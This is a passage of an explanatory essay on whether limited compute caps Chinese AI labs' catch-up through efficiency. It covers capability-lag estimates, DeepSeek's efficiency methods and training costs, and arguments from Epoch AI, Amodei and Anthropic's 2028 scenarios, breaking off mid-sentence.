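# Whether limited compute caps Chinese AI labs' catch-up through efficiency

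## Compute, efficiency and what it means to lag behind

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) build large AI models in competition with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other American companies. The Chinese companies have much less compute, the processing power used to train and run models. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese startups Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power. Startups are an extreme case, since large firms such as Alibaba have bigger budgets, but the national gap is also large. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution writes that the United States has roughly seven times China's compute capacity.

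The models themselves are much closer together. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since 2023, every model at the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time, has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a US government body that evaluates AI models. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI has a stake in the answer because it belongs to the government that restricts chip sales to China, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's average.

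A large shortfall in compute has therefore put Chinese labs months rather than years behind so far. It is still unclear whether more efficient use of limited compute can close the remaining gap, or whether the chip shortage will keep it constant or widen it.

Part of the shortage comes from US export controls, which restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The US introduced the chip rules in 2022 and tightened them in each of the next three years, according to the think tank CNAS (2025). DeepSeek's R1, a model that anyone could download, changed the debate in January 2025 because it came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks with perhaps a tenth of the training compute. This drew attention to how few chips a competitive model might need.

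### What labs use compute for

Most AI compute comes from accelerators, chips built for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100. Researchers measure it in chips or in operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications the chips perform.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts text and other data well. Training a bigger model, or training on more data, takes more operations and usually produces a more capable model.

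Post-training then shapes the pretrained model's skills and behaviour. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Every attempt means running the model, so long tasks use a lot of compute. OpenAI relied on this stage in 2025, when it trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

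Experiments take most of the research budget. Before a lab commits to a final training run, it tests ideas at small scale, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. Even so, the training cost of a single model covers only the last step of this research, so comparing two models' training costs omits most of both labs' compute.

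Labs also need compute for inference, which is running a trained model to produce answers. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between research and inference for around one billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A lab short of chips has to choose between serving customers and doing research, and customers bring in the revenue that pays for more chips.

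Because so many uses compete for the same chips, a shortage may not show up first in a lab's best model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), which defends export controls as a strategic tool, explains China's competitive models this way, arguing that controls constrain a whole ecosystem more easily than any single training run. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* similarly treats national totals of compute as less important than whether China can concentrate enough chips in at least one lab. By this reasoning, a Chinese lab might match an American training run while running far fewer experiments and serving far fewer users, so a competitive model is weak evidence that the lab has all the compute it needs.

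### Effective compute

Compute matters because a model's capability rises fairly predictably with the compute behind it, an empirical pattern that researchers call scaling. The returns diminish, with each tenfold increase in compute bringing roughly the same gain. If going from 1 unit to 10 raises capability by one step, the next step takes 100 units and the one after that takes 1,000. By this rough estimate, a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute would be one step behind rather than ten times worse. How many months behind that puts it depends on how fast both labs are advancing.

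Chips are only part of what moves a lab up these steps. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a lab gets from a given amount of compute, and it improves with better model designs, better training methods and (despite the name) better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the usual way to combine the two: effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. With invented numbers:

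- Leader: 100 units of compute × efficiency of 1 = 100 units of effective compute.
- Follower: 10 units of compute × efficiency of 4 = 40 units of effective compute.

The follower has a tenth of the leader's chips but four tenths of its effective compute. If the leader adopts the same methods, its effective compute rises from 100 to 400 and the follower is back at a tenth. A method that helps both equally doesn't change the ratio, so Epoch AI judges every proposed shortcut by whether it helps labs with little compute much more than labs with plenty.

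Real models show efficiency gains on this scale. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2023 with about 2.1×10²⁵ operations, while DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.4×10²⁴, less than a sixth as many. Yet the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scores 136.5 on the ECI, against 125.8 for the original GPT-4. Labs outside China made efficiency gains too. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), which scores about the same as R1 and took only slightly more training compute. DeepSeek had reached that level seven months earlier, which was a real achievement, but its lead was temporary.

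Published estimates of how fast pretraining efficiency improves across the field range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Epoch AI's best guess, which also covers post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

The multiplication also treats compute and efficiency as independent, but some methods save little compute in a small training run and a great deal in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to such methods. The estimate extrapolates from small experiments to runs many thousands of times larger, so the exact share is very uncertain. If the pattern holds, a lab with few chips gains less from the same method than a lab with many.

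### Two ways to measure a lag

A lag in months can mean two things. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level.

| Capability score | Leader reaches it | Follower reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | January 2030 | July 2030 |
| 110 | July 2030 | April 2031 |

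In July 2030 the follower has just reached 100, which the leader reached in January, so the backward-looking lag is six months. The leader is now at 110, which the follower won't reach until April 2031, so the forward-looking lag is nine months. The two lags differ because the leader took six months to go from 100 to 110 and the follower will take nine. If the follower took only four, the forward-looking lag would be the shorter of the two.

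Most published figures, including those of Epoch AI and CAISI above, measure the backward-looking lag, because it requires no forecast. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated both the backward-looking and forward-looking lags for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI announced on July 16, 2026. Scaling01 put its ECI score at about 155.5, a level that American models had reached roughly five months before. The forward-looking estimate used Claude Mythos Preview as the target, which Anthropic had announced in April 2026 and whose score scaling01 estimated at 161. Chinese models would reach that score in March 2027 on their general trend, and Moonshot would reach it in December 2026 on its own steeper trend. Scaling01 reports these as lags of 11 and 8.6 months, counting from the April announcement. Counted from the day of Kimi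 K3's release, the lags are a little under eight months and a little over five. The choice of starting date changes the forward-looking lag by about three months, which is more than half of the backward-looking lag.

All such figures concern the public frontier, meaning models that companies have announced and outsiders can assess in some way. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview about six weeks before the announcement. Chinese labs may also hold back models. Without knowing both delays, one cannot say how the lag between the labs' internal models compares with the public lag.

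Dividing a gap in scores by the frontier's rate of progress converts it into months. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When DeepSeek-V3.2 came out in December 2025, it scored 144.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0. At 14 points a year, the gap of 9.4 points amounts to eight months, and an earlier Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had reached DeepSeek-V3.2's level eight months before. This close agreement overstates the precision of the estimate, because the uncertainty interval around DeepSeek-V3.2's score spans about six points, or five months of progress at the same rate.

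### Short, shrinking or closing

Arguments about Chinese AI often conflate the claims that the lag is short, that it is shrinking, and that Chinese labs can take the lead, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Many analysts think the lag is short. Wang puts it at six to nine months. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan put it at several months or more.

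Whether the gap is shrinking is disputed. The German broadcaster DW says China has gone from up to five years behind to a few months, but nothing in Epoch AI's record since 2023 comes near five years. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, makes a more careful case. It divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. The time roughly halved from one era to the next. It was eight and a half months for reasoning models and about five to six for the agents that followed, meaning models that carry out long tasks with software tools. But not all open models are Chinese, and the American company Meta closed the initial gap in the earliest era. The comparison with the first model of an era also leaves out how far the leaders have advanced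 in the meantime. Tang Jie, who heads Z.ai and has little commercial reason to talk down Chinese models, has said that the gap with the United States may be widening.

No Chinese lab has taken the lead on the ECI. In November 2026 the two highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's index were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A shrinking lag does not by itself imply that this will change, because a lag that falls from eight months to four and then to two can keep halving without reaching zero. A follower can catch up by copying methods that the leader has already shown to work, or by training on the output of the leader's models, but neither helps once it has caught up. Of the routes to greater efficiency that Epoch AI considers, only faster innovation of a lab's own could put it ahead. Some Chinese companies may not need to overtake the leader, since Brookings' *Competing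 AI strategies for the US and China* describes an industry more concerned with efficient models and their wide adoption than with a race to the most advanced system.

Writers draw three different conclusions from the same record. Some think better algorithms, data and engineering can bring Chinese labs level with the frontier even with fewer chips. Others think limited compute will keep Chinese labs behind, and that the gap will grow as American companies build larger data centres. A third group expects the lag to stay roughly steady, because learning from leaders takes few enough resources that followers can keep pace, but doesn't let them pull ahead.

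## The case that efficiency can bring Chinese labs level

The optimistic view starts from the idea that a lab's effective compute is its physical compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency. A lab that can't get more chips can still get more out of each one, and a shortage gives Chinese engineers a stronger reason to try than their American rivals have. If the efficiency gains are large enough and continue, a Chinese lab could reach the frontier with a fraction of its rivals' hardware.

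Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said on a podcast in April 2026 that the world's best AI researchers, "because they are limited in compute, also come up with extremely smart algorithms" (quoted in Gordon, 2026, *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*). Huang has a commercial interest in this argument, since export controls stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to China. Gordon, an editor at Fortune, adds that the controls may have helped Chinese startups by making them learn to work with scarce processing power, and that the resulting efficiency let them cut prices.

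DeepSeek's engineers describe their own work in similar terms. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, argue that designing a model around its hardware makes large-scale training affordable, "leveling the playing field for smaller teams". Liang Wenfeng, a co-author and DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, has also said that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, never money. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes that remark, yet treats DeepSeek-V3 as evidence that better algorithms would keep raising capabilities even if compute stopped growing. It concludes that chip controls can't completely prevent a country from building models near the frontier, which, like Huang's claim, is weaker than a claim of parity.

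*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the chip controls of October 2022, Chinese research shifted towards compressing models and towards running and adapting them with less computation. Around major US policy events, developers also made more copies of China-associated language-model projects to work on. The increase was 0.143 copies per project per week, against 0.012 for US-associated projects. Open projects strengthen the case for catch-up through efficiency because labs can build on each other's improvements. The timing fits the idea that scarcity drives invention but doesn't prove it, since the rising cost of large models gave researchers other reasons to work on efficiency.

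### How DeepSeek's methods save compute

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which draws information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and holds most of the parameters. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token uses every parameter.

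A mixture-of-experts model splits the feed-forward part into many smaller networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the highest-scoring ones. In each mixture-of-experts layer, DeepSeek-V3 uses eight experts chosen this way and one that processes every token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each token uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, or 5.5%. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, which is almost ten times as many.

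The method reduces the number of operations but not the memory needed, because all 671 billion parameters have to be available. DeepSeek therefore spreads the model across many chips, which constantly send tokens to one another. If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, the chips holding those experts are overloaded while others sit idle. DeepSeek corrects this during training by slightly adjusting each expert's score, lowering it if the expert receives too many tokens and raising it if it receives too few.

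Traffic between chips was a particular problem for DeepSeek because it used the H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower connections than the H100 to comply with export rules. DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication and scheduled transfers to run while the other units were computing. This fits the scarcity argument well, because the export rules created the bottleneck that the engineers worked around.

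Attention also takes up memory. A model uses the earlier tokens to generate each new one, and it stores two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, to avoid recomputing them. This store, the KV cache, grows with the text and limits how many users a chip can serve at once. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the keys and values into one short list of numbers and stores only that. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 70 kilobytes per token, while Llama 3.1 405B needs 516, so a text of 128,000 tokens takes up about 9 gigabytes instead of 66. The compression mainly helps with serving users, since it does little to reduce training operations.

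DeepSeek also did most of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. These take half the memory, and in theory a chip can multiply them twice as fast. But an 8-bit format covers a narrow range, so scaling a group of values to fit one unusually large value can round the small ones to zero. DeepSeek scaled each small group of values separately, so a large value affected only its own group. It also used higher precision to add up the results and to run the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention. In tests on two smaller models, the training loss (a measure of prediction error) stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. The theoretical doubling in speed applies only to the main multiplications, so the speedup for a whole training run must be smaller.

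With full attention, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work, because twice as many tokens are each compared with twice as many others. The technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes sparse attention, which reduces this work. A component called the indexer scores every earlier token for relevance, and full attention then runs only on the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. For a text of n tokens, the main attention work grows in proportion to 2,048 × n instead of n². Near the end of a 128,000-token text, the model attends to about one in 60 earlier tokens. The indexer still scores all of them, but it is small and can run in 8-bit arithmetic.

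DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality from sparse attention, and the first sparse model scored four points higher than its predecessor on an outside test of reasoning over long texts. The method reportedly cut the cost of training and serving on long texts by more than half (Ding, 2026, *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs*). Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI all adopted versions of it within 13 months.

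Ding nevertheless suspects that sparse attention is one reason why open models have fallen further behind since mid-2026. Ding studies a task in which a model must combine information from the whole text to work out where to look, and then look there. A two-layer model with full attention can solve it perfectly. Ding proves that a sparse model does little better than guessing if it has too few layers for the length of the text, but can solve the task exactly if it has enough. If each layer selects 2,048 tokens, three layers are enough for a text of more than a million tokens, and DeepSeek-V3 has 61. The theorem therefore sets no practical limit on models of this size, although training might still fail to find the solution. That leaves only a coincidence in timing to support Ding's suspicion, and Ding accepts that differences in compute and training data also play a role.

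DeepSeek's best-known saving in post-training is in reinforcement learning, which needs a baseline to tell whether an attempt went better or worse than expected. A standard method, PPO, trains a second model called a critic to predict that baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a method called GRPO that needs no critic. The model answers the same question several times, and the group's average score is the baseline. If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so training makes the first attempt more likely and the others less likely. Dropping the critic saves the compute and memory needed to train and store it, and the amount saved depends on the critic's size.

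DeepSeek's figures for R1 show how cheap this stage could be. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the following amounts:

- R1-Zero, a preliminary version: 512 chips × 198 hours ≈ 101,000 GPU-hours
- R1 itself: 512 chips × 80 hours ≈ 41,000 GPU-hours
- Creating training data: 5,000 GPU-hours

The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $295,000 at $2 an hour. It excludes the cost of V3, which supplied the starting model, and of earlier experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek soon spent much more on post-training. By V3.2, that budget exceeded 10% of the pretraining cost, and the company credited the extra compute for the model's gains in reasoning. DeepSeek still needed compute after reinforcement learning became cheaper, because it found more reinforcement learning worthwhile.

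### The $5.6 million training bill

DeepSeek-V3 became famous for how little it cost to train. DeepSeek reports that pretraining took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or 2.664 million GPU-hours for the full 14.8 trillion tokens. That is about 54 days on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The rest of the training cost came from a stage that taught the model to handle longer texts, and from post-training.

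| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **Total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total is what the GPU-hours would have cost to rent. It isn't the price of the chips, although Gordon describes it as $5.6 million "worth of processors". At an illustrative $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million to buy, excluding buildings, networking and power.

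The bill also leaves out staff and, as DeepSeek states, earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. To check 8-bit training, for example, DeepSeek trained a model about the size of DeepSeek-V2, V3's predecessor, on roughly a trillion tokens. By Zhao and colleagues' figures, V2 needs 155 billion operations per token, so one such run would take about 4% of the operations in V3's pretraining, and a comparison with 16-bit training needs two runs. The post-training line also omits the development of the R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

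Denain and Wu's estimates for other labs give a rough idea of DeepSeek's total spending on research compute. If final training runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of that spending, as at the labs they studied, a $5.6 million run implies a total of between $25 million and $58 million. That is still low by the standards of American labs, but it is four to ten times the well-known $5.6 million figure.

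Some critics doubt DeepSeek's self-reported GPU-hours, but outsiders can check whether the figure is plausible. At 250 billion operations per token, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 3.7×10²⁴ operations, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4×10²⁴. To finish in 2.664 million GPU-hours, each chip would have had to average about 390 trillion operations a second, around a fifth of the H800's rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic. A competent team could comfortably reach that rate. The reported figure could still be false, but the calculation shows that DeepSeek could have achieved it without a hidden cluster.

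The stronger reply to the critics is to compare V3 with another model on the same basis. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* gives 30.84 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times as many as for V3, on better chips and for similar or worse performance. Neither figure includes earlier research, so the saving is real despite the criticism. But Llama is a favorable comparison for V3, because Meta chose a dense design when mixture-of-experts models already existed, and it didn't have the best American model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no comparable figures, so the elevenfold gap is weak evidence of how efficient the leading labs were.

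### The models of 2026

DeepSeek has continued to find savings since V3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report, describes two ways to reduce what attention has to process. One merges small groups of neighbouring tokens into single entries and selects only the most relevant entries. The other merges much larger groups and attends to all the resulting entries. DeepSeek estimates that, with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations V3.2 needs for each new token and 10% of the KV cache, despite being the larger model. The savings are smaller for short texts, where attention is a small part of the work.

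*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) goes further with a model that has 552 billion parameters in its main network but uses only about 8 billion per token when reading and 16 billion when writing. When the model reads a prompt, most tokens pass through only the lower half of its 40 layers, and the output of that half also supplies the keys and values for the upper half. This suits agents, which may read an entire code repository to write a few lines. Several layers also share one KV cache, which DeepSeek stores in 4-bit numbers. The main part of the cache takes 890 bytes per token, so a million tokens need less than a gigabyte, compared with about 70 gigabytes at V3's 70 kilobytes per token.

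Training costs are harder to compare because DeepSeek's two 2026 reports, unlike V3's, don't state them. The last column of the table estimates pretraining compute using a common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter for each token, which leaves out attention. For V4.1-Flash, the estimate uses 16 billion active parameters because training has to run both halves of the network.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Rough pretraining operations |
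|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3×10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7×10²⁴ |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | 45 trillion | 4.3×10²⁴ |

On this estimate, pretraining V4-Pro took less than half the compute that Epoch AI estimates for 2023's GPT-4, which supports the case for efficiency. But it took about three times as much as V3. DeepSeek both improved its methods and used more compute, so efficiency can't explain all the progress from V3 to V4.

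V4.1-Flash is the better evidence. DeepSeek says that before post-training, the model matches V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding, and does 5% to 10% better on tests held back from development. If so, DeepSeek reached the same level with less than half the pretraining compute. It released the two models less than five months apart.

The performance claims are DeepSeek's own. Anyone can download the models and check their parameter counts or KV cache sizes, but not how much compute went into them. DeepSeek puts V4-Pro three to six months behind the frontier, compared with CAISI's estimate of eight months. It also says that V4.1-Flash trails what it calls "giant models" on agent tasks that demand expert scientific knowledge, and trails closed systems on work with images.

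Outside evidence on running costs is better. V4-Pro launched at $3.48 per million output tokens, when OpenAI and Anthropic charged $30 and $25. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports tests of the model on several kinds of chip and finds that it is cheap to serve, which suggests that the low price doesn't simply reflect DeepSeek accepting low profits or losses. On Nvidia's GB300 systems, serving the model cost about $0.16 per million output tokens for one typical mix of long prompts and short answers. Better software alone raised the output of B200 chips per unit of electricity by about two thirds in six weeks. However, US rules bar the sale of both chips to China, and American companies can use the same open-source software.

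Cheap tokens are also a smaller advantage if a model needs more of them. V3.2-Speciale, a variant that DeepSeek trained to reason at length, almost equalled Google's Gemini 3 Pro in competitive programming, with a rating of 2,701 against 2,708, but it used about 77,000 tokens per problem to Gemini's 22,000. DeepSeek called this a remaining weakness and has since worked on it. In October 2026 an update to V4.1-Flash cut the average cost of an agent task from 3.3 yuan to 1.3, according to Huxiu's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026), an analysis for investors. The model gave shorter answers, needed fewer retries and reused more stored text. The update mainly made the same level of ability cheaper. The model got somewhat better at programming but showed no clear improvement on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge.

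Z.ai makes the boldest claim about size. On November 23, 2026, it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters, roughly three to four times its size. But Z.ai is a listed company with an interest in reassuring investors, and parameter count is a poor measure of compute, which depends on how many parameters each token uses and how much text the model trains on. A convincing test would compare GLM-5.4's training compute and independent benchmark scores with those of the larger models.

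Z.ai's plans suggest that the design doesn't remove the need for size. Its next flagship, the delayed GLM-5.5, has roughly three trillion parameters. DeepSeek drew a similar conclusion in its V3.2 report, where it attributed the model's narrower knowledge to less training compute than its closed rivals had, and planned to scale up pretraining. Better methods do make each additional chip more useful, as supporters of the efficiency case can argue, but that makes efficiency a complement to compute. The labs that have gone furthest with efficiency still want more of both.

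### What falling costs allow

The broadest argument for catching up is that AI is getting cheaper across the whole industry. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a result that costs $100 today would cost about $8 in a year and 60 cents in two. According to an older Stanford estimate, which Jin and colleagues cite, running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 became more than 280 times cheaper in the 23 months to October 2024, or about 19-fold a year.

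These figures support the claim that capabilities don't stay expensive. At Epoch AI's rate, by the time a company eight months behind the leader offers a given level of ability, that level costs less than a fifth of its original price. A cheap model with eight-month-old abilities is good enough for many customers. A government that wants to keep a particular capability from a rival can therefore expect chip controls to delay the rival, but not to keep the capability scarce for long.

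But both estimates measure the cost of running models, not of training them, and both describe levels of ability that models have already reached. The cost of setting a new record can rise while the cost of matching an old one falls. Efficiency gains also help labs outside China. Huxiu judged that Anthropic's small model Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, offered better value than most Chinese models of similar ability, which it called a first for a North American model.

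A similar fall in training costs wouldn't bring a follower level with the leader either. Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute, a follower has 10, and both use the same methods, which improve tenfold a year. Tenfold is Epoch AI's best guess for the actual rate, but it is very uncertain.

| Year | Efficiency | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
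| 2 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The follower reaches each of the leader's levels with a tenth of the chips, but it does so a year later and stays a year behind. To draw level, it has to improve its methods faster than the leader does. Closing a tenfold gap in three years would take improvement of about 21-fold a year against the leader's tenfold, even if the leader's advantage in chips stopped growing.

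DeepSeek's published record doesn't show a pace like that. V4.1-Flash used less than half the compute of V4-Pro and came out less than five months later, which works out to an efficiency gain of roughly eightfold a year if the release dates reflect when DeepSeek developed the two models. One pair of models is weak evidence, and the figure leaves out any gains from post-training. Still, eightfold is close to Epoch AI's estimate for the field as a whole, and to catch up through efficiency, Chinese labs would have to improve much faster than the field for several years in a row.

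## The case that limited compute keeps Chinese labs behind

People who expect the chip shortage to hold Chinese labs back mostly accept that DeepSeek's savings are real but deny that such savings can close the gap. The best-known version of this argument is Dario Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, about a week after R1 came out. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, and had called for stricter chip controls a few weeks earlier.

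### Richer labs use the same methods

Amodei calls an improvement in efficiency a compute multiplier. In his example, a model that solves 40% of important coding tasks costs $10 million to train, and a twofold multiplier cuts that to $5 million. Amodei argues that leading labs put the saving into training a more capable model, because that model is worth far more than the money saved. A lab that still spends $10 million gets a model that would have cost $20 million before. A richer lab does the same with its bigger budget, so the ratio between the two labs' effective budgets stays the same.

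Amodei writes that leading labs regularly find such multipliers. Most are small, around 1.2, some are about 2, and a very few are about 10. He guessed that together they cut the cost of a given ability about fourfold a year, and so judged DeepSeek-V3 to be roughly on trend. V3 was still worse than American models from about a year earlier, by a gap he put at a factor of two in training cost. Multiplying the two factors gives eight, so V3 would be on trend at about an eighth of those models' cost. Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If that means $20 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost about four to nine times as much as V3, which cost $5.6 million. Outsiders can't check Sonnet's cost, though, and the fourfold rate was Amodei's guess.

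The argument also depends on methods spreading from the efficient lab to the one with more compute. DeepSeek's methods spread because it publishes its designs and model weights. American labs publish much less, so Chinese labs have to rediscover American methods. In a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said that technology has no secrets but that replication takes time and money. Labs that copy closed models face a longer delay than labs that read DeepSeek's papers.

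### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, gave the argument its general form more than a year before R1, adapting earlier work on data efficiency. In their model, performance depends on how much a lab spends on training compute. It rises with spending, and the whole curve moves up over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. This has two effects:

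- **Access effect:** a given level of performance costs less than before, so more labs can reach it.
- **Performance effect:** a given budget yields more performance than before, so the lab with the biggest budget can reach a level that nobody has reached.

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The drop put such a classifier within almost anyone's reach (the access effect) and let someone who still had $1,000 to spend train a better one (the performance effect). When a cheap Chinese model matches last year's American model, observers see the access effect. The performance effect is easier to overlook because it appears in a different model, which the leader may not have released yet.

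If two labs get the same performance from the same amount of compute, the one that spends more on compute stays ahead. Pilz and colleagues allow for exceptions. Followers catch up on tasks where the leader has almost no room to improve, such as reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. A leader can also release its model's parameters, which spares followers the cost of training. Overall, though, Pilz and colleagues expected leaders to pull further ahead, because the biggest spenders had raised their budgets fastest and could keep some of their methods private.

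Their model shows who leads, but not by how much. The idea of effective compute gives a rough answer. If both labs use the same methods at the same time, and capability depends only on effective compute, the backward-looking lag is:

lag in years = log(shortage) ÷ log(growth)

The shortage is the leader's compute divided by the follower's. Growth is the factor by which the leader's effective compute rises each year, counting both more chips and better methods. The table gives the lag in months for illustrative values of both.

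| Yearly growth of leader's effective compute | 3-fold shortage | 10-fold shortage | 20-fold shortage | 100-fold shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 10 | 20 | 26 | 40 |
| 10-fold | 6 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| 30-fold | 4 | 8 | 11 | 16 |

Faster progress shortens the lag, because the leader passed the follower's current level more recently. If the compute shortage stays at tenfold, the lag therefore stays steady, or shrinks if progress speeds up. The lag would widen only if the shortage kept growing or the follower's methods also fell behind.

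### How a shortage can feed itself

Supporters of the argument think compute helps a lab get more compute and better methods. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, calls algorithmic improvements "both a function and a multiplier of compute". These improvements let a lab get more from its chips, but finding them requires experiments, which also need chips. A lab with more compute can test more ideas and so should find more improvements.

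Anthropic argues that Chinese labs have neither enough domestic compute to compete nor the revenue and capital to pay for more chips.

At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of compute into next-generation research, while meeting delivery commitments takes up most of what his side has, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Because customers and research compete for the same chips, the gap in research compute can be larger than the gap in total compute. As a hypothetical example, suppose an American lab has 100 units of compute and uses 50 to serve customers, while a Chinese lab has 10 and uses eight. The American lab has ten times as much compute overall but 25 times as much for research.

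As AI agents do more of the work of AI research, how much research a lab can do depends increasingly on how many copies of its models it can run. Anthropic expects this to turn an advantage in compute into a lasting lead. The size of the effect is still uncertain, but DeepSeek is also counting on it. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, a translation of an unconfirmed recording, Liang tells investors that DeepSeek's next model should first of all speed up the company's own development.

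These loops don't completely exclude Chinese labs. Anthropic itself says these labs use American models as tools in their research, so they get some of the benefit of better agents without building them. In the same recording, Liang says exploratory research on new ideas needs very few chips. That may be true of the first test of an idea, but a lab needs larger tests before it can trust a method at full scale. DeepSeek's check of 8-bit training, for example, required runs on about a trillion tokens.

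### Anthropic's 2028 scenarios

Anthropic published the paper in May 2026. It describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time the company expects AI to be transforming economies and military power. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply abroad.

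The longer lead is conditional. Anthropic says it "may be possible" if the United States and its allies act on two channels that it blames for the short lag today:

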